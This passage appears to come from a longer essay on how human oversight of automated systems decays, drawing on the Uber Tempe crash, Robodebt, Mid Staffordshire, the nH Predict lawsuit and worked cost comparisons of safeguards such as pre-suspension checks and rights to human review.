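The third protection was a camera that faced the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber kept no count of the recordings they checked, so nobody could tell what share of the violators they had caught. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award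 for the last quarter of 2017.

A small random check might have been enough. A supervisor who looked at ten random moments of Vasquez's last trip would have had a 98% chance of seeing her looking down in at least one. One downward glance proves little, because operators had to use the tablet, but the supervisor would have seen three or four on average, which would have been a good reason to watch the whole recording. Nobody knows whether she had behaved the same way on earlier trips.

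Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

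When Uber resumed testing nine months later, each car had two operators and a camera system that warned the driver and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had stopped the interference by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. Uber could apparently have restored these protections earlier, though it would have taken some time and money.

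### Who took the blame

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. In September 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

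The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read messages on her work phone, in a program for Uber employees. Streaming records confirm that the show was playing throughout the trip, but the phone in the console was out of the camera's view. If the lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but more of the responsibility would lie with Uber.

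Madeleine Clare Elish uses this crash to introduce the idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person near an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

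The Three Mile Island accident fits the idea better than Tempe. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had cut back the reactor's cooling. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tanks that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began and chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

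Vasquez had more control than those operators. She could see the road, the brakes worked, and she knew her employer banned phones. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to see the danger before the alarm, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for looking away.

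It was still unfair that she was the only person a court punished. She couldn't hire a second operator, restore the Volvo's braking or make her supervisors watch the recordings. Research on vigilance also suggests that even a conscientious operator, alone and at night, would have struggled to keep watching a car that nearly always drove well. One way to look for a moral crumple zone is to list who could have changed each cause of an accident and compare that list with the people who were punished. In Tempe, most of the causes could have been changed by people who were not punished.

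### The same steps with AI agents

Suppose the trading company requires two developers to review every change that its coding agent makes to the order-handling system. After six good months, it drops the second reviewer so that each developer can supervise twice as many agents. An old set of release tests conflicts with the agent's tools and often raises false alarms, so an engineer switches it off until someone has time to fix it. Another engineer delays security alerts by an hour because most resolve themselves. The company records how long each developer spends on a review, but nobody looks at the records.

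Each decision has a sensible reason, and the company saves time immediately. The remaining reviewer now has more changes to read while idle agents wait, a pressure that Anthropic's employees have also described. Eventually a change goes live that loses orders when two customers cancel at the same moment. One developer approved it, and an investigator who starts with the approval will find that the developer spent 40 seconds reviewing the change. To find the other causes, the investigator has to ask why there was only one reviewer and when the old tests last ran.

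Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor supervision of AI agents could also affect later models, because companies can train those models on people's responses to an agent. This may be a problem that the Uber car did not have. If a tired developer approves a risky action and that approval becomes training data, the next model may learn to take the same risk more often. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential effect, and its size would depend on how a company selects its training data.

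### Early signs that somebody can count

Managers can look for this kind of decline before anyone gets hurt. Each of the signs below can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | What to count | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising approval rate | Share of proposals that supervisors approve, for each type of work | The agent has improved |
| Shorter reviews | Typical time per claim, or per 100 lines of code | The cases are simpler or the tools are better |
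| More waived checks | Number of waivers, and how often people renew them | The check never found anything useful |
| Fewer reported near misses | Reports per 1,000 agent runs | Fewer near misses are happening |

An independent audit helps show whether a rising approval rate reflects less careful review or better proposals. Suppose the benefits program proposes 400 suspensions a month, and the approval rate rises from 94% to 98%. Caseworkers now reject 8 proposals a month instead of 24. If the audit finds that 5% of proposals are still wrong, caseworkers receive about 20 wrong proposals a month and approve at least 12 of them. If it finds that the share of wrong proposals has fallen to 1%, the higher approval rate is probably good news.

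Managers should compare each count with a fixed starting point, such as the month after the last full review of the process. In the office where checks get 3% faster every month, this comparison would show that the time spent on each check had fallen by 17% after six months and 31% after a year. Comparing each month only with the previous one repeats NASA's mistake of judging each damaged O-ring by the one before.

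Any waiver of a check needs an expiry date. When the date comes, somebody outside the team should decide whether to restore the check, extend the waiver for a stated reason or abolish the check openly. If people renew the waiver for every release, they have in practice abolished the check, but the manual still lists it and managers may still count on it.

These signs help detect gradual decline. But a company that suddenly removes its second reviewer needs to assess the risk beforehand, because the harm may happen before the approval rate rises.

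### How much drift explains

People who know that an accident happened can easily see what led to it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Yet Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a manager who looked only at that record would have had little reason to expect a death. Rasmussen argued that after an accident investigators can nearly always find someone to blame for breaking a rule, because people rarely follow instructions to the letter.

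The documents partly answer this objection. Ray wrote his warnings years before *Challenger* flew, and Uber had trained its operators to deal with the kind of pedestrian its software could not anticipate. But these cases don't show how many other warnings at NASA or Uber turned out to be wrong. To find out how well the early signs predict accidents, researchers would have to record the signs in many organisations and then count the accidents that follow. Until then, a manager should treat a rising approval rate as a reason for an audit, not as proof of decline.

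Most departures from procedure harm nobody, and some are improvements. Rasmussen noted that civil servants can go on strike just by following every rule. Suppose a shortcut saves five minutes on each of 10,000 claims a year. At £25 an hour, that saves nearly £21,000. If it lets through ten more wrong suspensions that cost claimants £800 each, the loss is £8,000, and the office may reasonably decide to keep the shortcut, as long as it finds those claimants and repays them. But the office needs somebody to measure the extra errors before it can make that decision, and nobody has a reason to measure them when a shortcut spreads quietly. An office that tests a shortcut and then writes it into the procedure gets the same saving and knows the risk.

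In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their safety culture, because they combine two features. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can understand it and step in.

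Three Mile Island was his main example. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as it should, but a relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because each one brings parts that can interact in new ways.

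Perrow's theory doesn't explain Tempe very well. The software met a foreseeable hazard, the operator was looking away, and Uber had removed protections that would probably have helped. Better management could have prevented that crash without making the car simpler. The theory may fit AI agents better when several of them pass work to one another, share databases and act within seconds. Even careful, well-trained supervisors could then face a combination of errors that nobody had imagined.

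It is hard to test how often this happens, because investigators can usually find signs of both complexity and poor management when they look. An employer can still reduce the coupling. The trading company can release each change to 1% of customers for a day before releasing it to everyone. The benefits office can tell the claimant about a suspension straight away but wait ten days before it takes effect, which gives people time to find an unforeseen mistake before the rent is due.

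## When targets count for more than the people affected

A ten-day delay before a suspension takes effect helps a claimant only if she can reach someone with the power to change the decision. Many people in Australia couldn't do so under the scheme that came to be called Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people who had received benefits, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

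### How averaging created false debts

The government's target was savings, which it eventually expected to reach about A$4.7 billion, mainly by recovering benefits from people who had earned too much to qualify for what they received.

Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculated each payment from what a person earned that fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals from employers. When the records didn't match, Centrelink asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, a computer spread the annual income evenly over the year and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt.

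A hypothetical student works full-time from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Under a simplified version of the rules, she gets A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | None (she didn't claim) | A$600 |
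| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None (she didn't claim) | A$150 |

She had reported her income correctly and owed nothing, but the averaged figures make it look as if Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights from January, or A$5,850 in total. Centrelink could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

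Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But the policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the official inquiry and found that almost no recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Before the scheme, officers mostly treated a mismatch in the records as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips before deciding that someone owed money. The scheme left that work to recipients, who sometimes needed payslips from five years earlier. The online version, which began in 2016, raised many debts without an officer looking at them.

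Officers who still dealt with recipients could see that some debts were wrong. They could correct a debt if the person found the payslips, but they couldn't stop the averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to warn that it was taking money from people who didn't owe it, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers set up proper ways to receive and answer feedback from frontline staff, and that senior officials spend some time serving the public themselves.

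In late 2014, before the first pilot, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless said the scheme needed no change in the law. In 2017, Terry Carney, who heard benefit appeals at a tribunal, ruled several times that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, few other recipients could learn of them. An outside law firm also concluded in 2018 that the method was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Royal Commission recommended that departments record why they leave legal advice in draft, and that the tribunal's successor publish its important rulings on benefits.

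In November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, the government conceded in court that averaging alone couldn't support a debt. The next year it settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Before that last payment, the scheme had already left the government about A$565 million worse off.

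Money could not make up for some of the harm. Two mothers told the public hearings about sons who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### Mid Staffordshire, a case without AI

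Between 2005 and 2009, some patients at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England went without food, water or clean sheets. In those years, the trust convinced the authorities that it was doing well enough to become a "foundation trust", a status that gave it more independence from the government. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, concluded in the *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) that the trust had put gaining this status, meeting its waiting-time targets and balancing its budget ahead of acceptable care.

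The best-known target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. The trust also tried to save about £10 million in one year, largely by cutting staff. Nurses could see that a patient hadn't eaten or that nobody had answered a call bell, but they couldn't hire more nurses. Helene Donnelly, who worked in the emergency department, told the inquiry that senior nurses had told staff to falsify waiting times. She reported this repeatedly, and some of her colleagues threatened her.

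Officials further away relied heavily on figures and assurances from the trust. The regional health authority and the Department of Health examined the trust before its promotion, and local scrutiny committees found no systemic failings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*. The failings came to light partly because of the hospital's mortality rates, but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Julie Bailey started the group after her mother died in the hospital in November 2007. The trust was promoted three months later, and the national regulator didn't publish its findings of serious failings until March 2009, about four years after the poor care began.

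News reports often said that the failings caused up to 1,200 deaths, a figure that also appears in Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013). The figure came from comparing the number of deaths with the number expected for similar patients. This comparison can justify an investigation, but it can't show which deaths better care would have prevented, or even that poor care caused the difference. The relatives could describe exactly what went wrong for one patient but not how common it was, so investigators needed both kinds of evidence.

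### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health cover. One of them, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

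In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that the company set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. They say it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to the average stay of 30 such patients, an employee would have about five extra days for all of them, which is less than one patient would use by staying another week.

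The plaintiffs rely partly on reporting by the health news site STAT (2023), which found that employees had objected in 2021 when people higher up refused to pay for longer stays, including for some patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. Outside the company, an employee at a small nursing home alerted reporters, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. STAT reported that in early November 2023, managers told reviewers to stop following the restrictions and use more of their own discretion.

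UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. The company's earlier *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. It says that only physicians may deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

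Even on this account, the software can affect what happens to a patient. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing home. If it predicts a shorter stay, the check may come earlier, which gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. The company says that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement. Records of how managers treated coordinators who often chose later dates would therefore be useful evidence for either side.

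In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue two claims based on their insurance contracts. The main question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including some about staff evaluations and pay, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

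No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether to give the plaintiffs permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request that permission, and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

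The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth disputes that figure. Even if it is correct, the error rate across all denials may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of denials across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, at least about 10% of all denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 98%, because nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

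### Why the results can look good

An overall error rate can improve while one group of people is treated worse. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants, 500 of whom have irregular earnings. Before an update, its program makes mistakes in 30 of those 500 cases and 40 of the others. After the update, it makes mistakes in 45 of the 500 and 5 of the others. The overall error rate has fallen from 0.7% to 0.5%, but the rate for people with irregular earnings has risen from 6% to 9%. A manager who sees only the overall rate has no reason to look for this rise. Some of it could be chance, so the manager should check whether it continues.

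Harm also gets less attention when the people it affects have little influence. An 85-year-old recovering from a fracture may be too ill to argue with an insurer. A hospital patient's daughter may hesitate to complain about nurses who will be alone with her mother that night. Officials may doubt the honesty of people on benefits. According to a summary of the Robodebt inquiry's report, released by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), welfare fraud was tiny, although ministers had for years given a different impression.

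Appealing takes time, documents and some confidence that it will work, so most people don't. If the benefits program wrongly suspends 50 people a month, and they appeal and win at the rates Potter gives, six will appeal and about five will win. If each person loses £800, the office will repay £4,000 of the £40,000 it wrongly withheld and keep the other £36,000. If it counts only successful appeals as errors, it will record that one in 80 of its 400 monthly suspensions was wrong, when the true figure is one in eight.

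Managers make this worse when they judge staff mainly by how many cases they finish. A caseworker who must complete 50 cases in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each. If she spends 20 minutes on the phone with each of five claimants whose suspensions look doubtful, she will finish about ten fewer cases, and her manager will see only the shortfall.

### What this work does to supervisors

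A caseworker in that position may get tired, and may also come to feel that she is doing wrong. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Brett Litz and colleagues developed the idea in 2009 to describe what some soldiers suffer after war. Unlike fatigue, moral injury has a cause that rest doesn't remove, since a caseworker who thinks the suspensions are unjust will face the same suspensions after a week's holiday.

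Few researchers have measured moral injury in people who supervise AI decisions. The Royal Commission recommended more support from social workers for Centrelink's staff as well as for recipients. This suggests that the scheme distressed both groups, but it doesn't show how many staff suffered or how their distress affected their decisions.

The closest evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts that software or users have flagged should stay online. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed about 200 of them for a 2024 study and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed, while supportive colleagues seemed to help. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators. Neither the settlement nor a survey at one point in time can prove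 that the work caused the distress.

The work may also affect what moderators believe. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a company that moderated Facebook posts in Arizona. Some described colleagues who had begun to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to assess. A dozen interviews can't show how common this is, and violent videos are very different from benefit claims. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that people can look at distorted material all day without it changing their sense of what is normal. A caseworker who reads hundreds of allegations of overpayment a week might come to expect dishonesty.

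There is better evidence that fatigue makes people more likely to choose the easier option. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) examined nearly 22,000 visits to doctors for coughs, sore throats and similar infections. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of getting an antibiotic were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a doctor's session than in the first. Prescribing a drug is often quicker than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. For a caseworker, the quicker choice is usually to accept the program's proposal.

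Moral injury could have a different effect, because the people who object most strongly may resign. If five of an office's 20 caseworkers raise most of the objections and three of them leave, the office will record fewer objections even though nothing has improved. Exit interviews can reveal this if someone other than the manager conducts them. The office can limit fatigue with breaks, shorter sessions and a change of task. To reduce moral injury, it also has to let caseworkers refuse or correct decisions they think are wrong, and it has to tell them what happened to the cases they referred to more senior staff.

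### In defence of targets

None of this shows that organisations should abandon targets. The four-hour limit that Mid Staffordshire's staff felt pressure to meet probably saved lives across England. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them within 30 days by about 14%. The exact figures are uncertain because they had to infer how long these patients would have waited without the target. But long waits in emergency departments are dangerous, and staff without a deadline may let them grow.

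Discretion can also be unfair. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared the decisions of American immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The cases can't have differed enough to explain that gap. An applicant who drew the first judge would have been better off with a firm rule, or perhaps with a well-tested program. Caseworkers who depart from a program's proposals can favour people who are polite, articulate or similar to themselves.

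A manager therefore needs to know whether a target measures something that the affected people want. Patients want to be seen quickly, so the four-hour limit was at least related to something they wanted, although it didn't measure whether anyone fed them afterwards. Robodebt's target was savings, and a false debt counted towards it as much as a real one until somebody successfully challenged the debt. It would be reasonable to use nH Predict's estimates to plan a patient's discharge, but punishing staff whose patients need longer, as the plaintiffs allege happened, would turn those estimates into limits.

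A target also needs a way to handle exceptions. The benefits office could expect caseworkers to follow the program in most cases, let them depart from it if they give a reason, and have somebody compare those reasons across the team. This would show whether one caseworker is unusually lenient, without forcing the others to approve decisions they know are wrong.

### Four safeguards compared

The office can limit how much any one claimant loses, check each suspension before it takes effect, talk to the claimant first, or give claimants the right to have a person reconsider the decision. The table compares these options for a program that proposes 400 suspensions a month, of which 50 are wrong and would cost the claimant £800 each. Staff time costs £25 an hour.

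| Safeguard | Assumption | Monthly cost to the office | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | £0 | 50 people lose £800 each |
| Limit on loss | The office withholds at most £200 until someone has spoken to the claimant | £210,000 in payments that it may have to recover | 50 people lose £200 each |
| Check before payment stops | Half an hour per case; caseworkers catch three-quarters of the errors | £5,000 | 12 or 13 people lose £800 each |
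| Phone call before payment stops | Ten minutes per case; half the claimants answer, and those wrongly suspended can explain why | About £1,700 | 25 people lose £800 each |
| Human decision on request | Half an hour per request; claimants ask and win at the rates Potter gives | About £600 | 45 people lose £800 each |

The limit and the check leave the same total loss, about £10,000, but anyone who wants to protect individuals from serious harm will prefer the limit. The limit costs much more at first, because 350 people keep receiving money they aren't entitled to. On these figures, it saves claimants £30,000, so to break even the office would have to recover about 86% of the extra payments later. The office would also have to send debt notices, some of which would be wrong. A limit makes more sense where the sums are small or the program is new and nobody knows its error rate.

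Having caseworkers check decisions before payments stop is probably the best single choice for this office, but only if they really catch three-quarters of the errors. UnitedHealth says a physician already reviews every case before it denies care, so having such a check doesn't prove that it works. An office should test its caseworkers with planted errors and find out what happens to those who often disagree with the program.

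Talking to claimants provides information that no file contains. A student can explain in one minute that her job ended in December. These conversations may also make caseworkers take more care. Adam Grant and colleagues (2007) had university fundraisers spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship depended on donations. A month later, the fundraisers were spending more than twice as long on the phone each week as before. That shows greater effort but doesn't show better judgement, and caseworkers may feel more sympathy for claimants who tell their stories well. Claimants who don't answer may be ill, homeless or afraid of the office. The office shouldn't treat their silence as agreement, as Centrelink in effect did when it averaged the income of people who hadn't replied.

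A right to a human decision is the least expensive safeguard to provide because few people use it, which also means it protects few people. It is still worth having because it may be the only remedy for someone the other safeguards missed. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows exceptions, they can often still demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organisation therefore can't necessarily avoid the law by having an employee pass the score on.

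The person who reconsiders the case must have enough time to study it, the power to change the outcome and no reason to fear changing it. Otherwise, the claimant gains nothing, and the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that somebody else controlled. The Royal Commission also recommended that Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, should generally not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it. Under the same principle, the agency would keep paying a suspended benefit during the review, so that a claimant with no savings could afford to wait.
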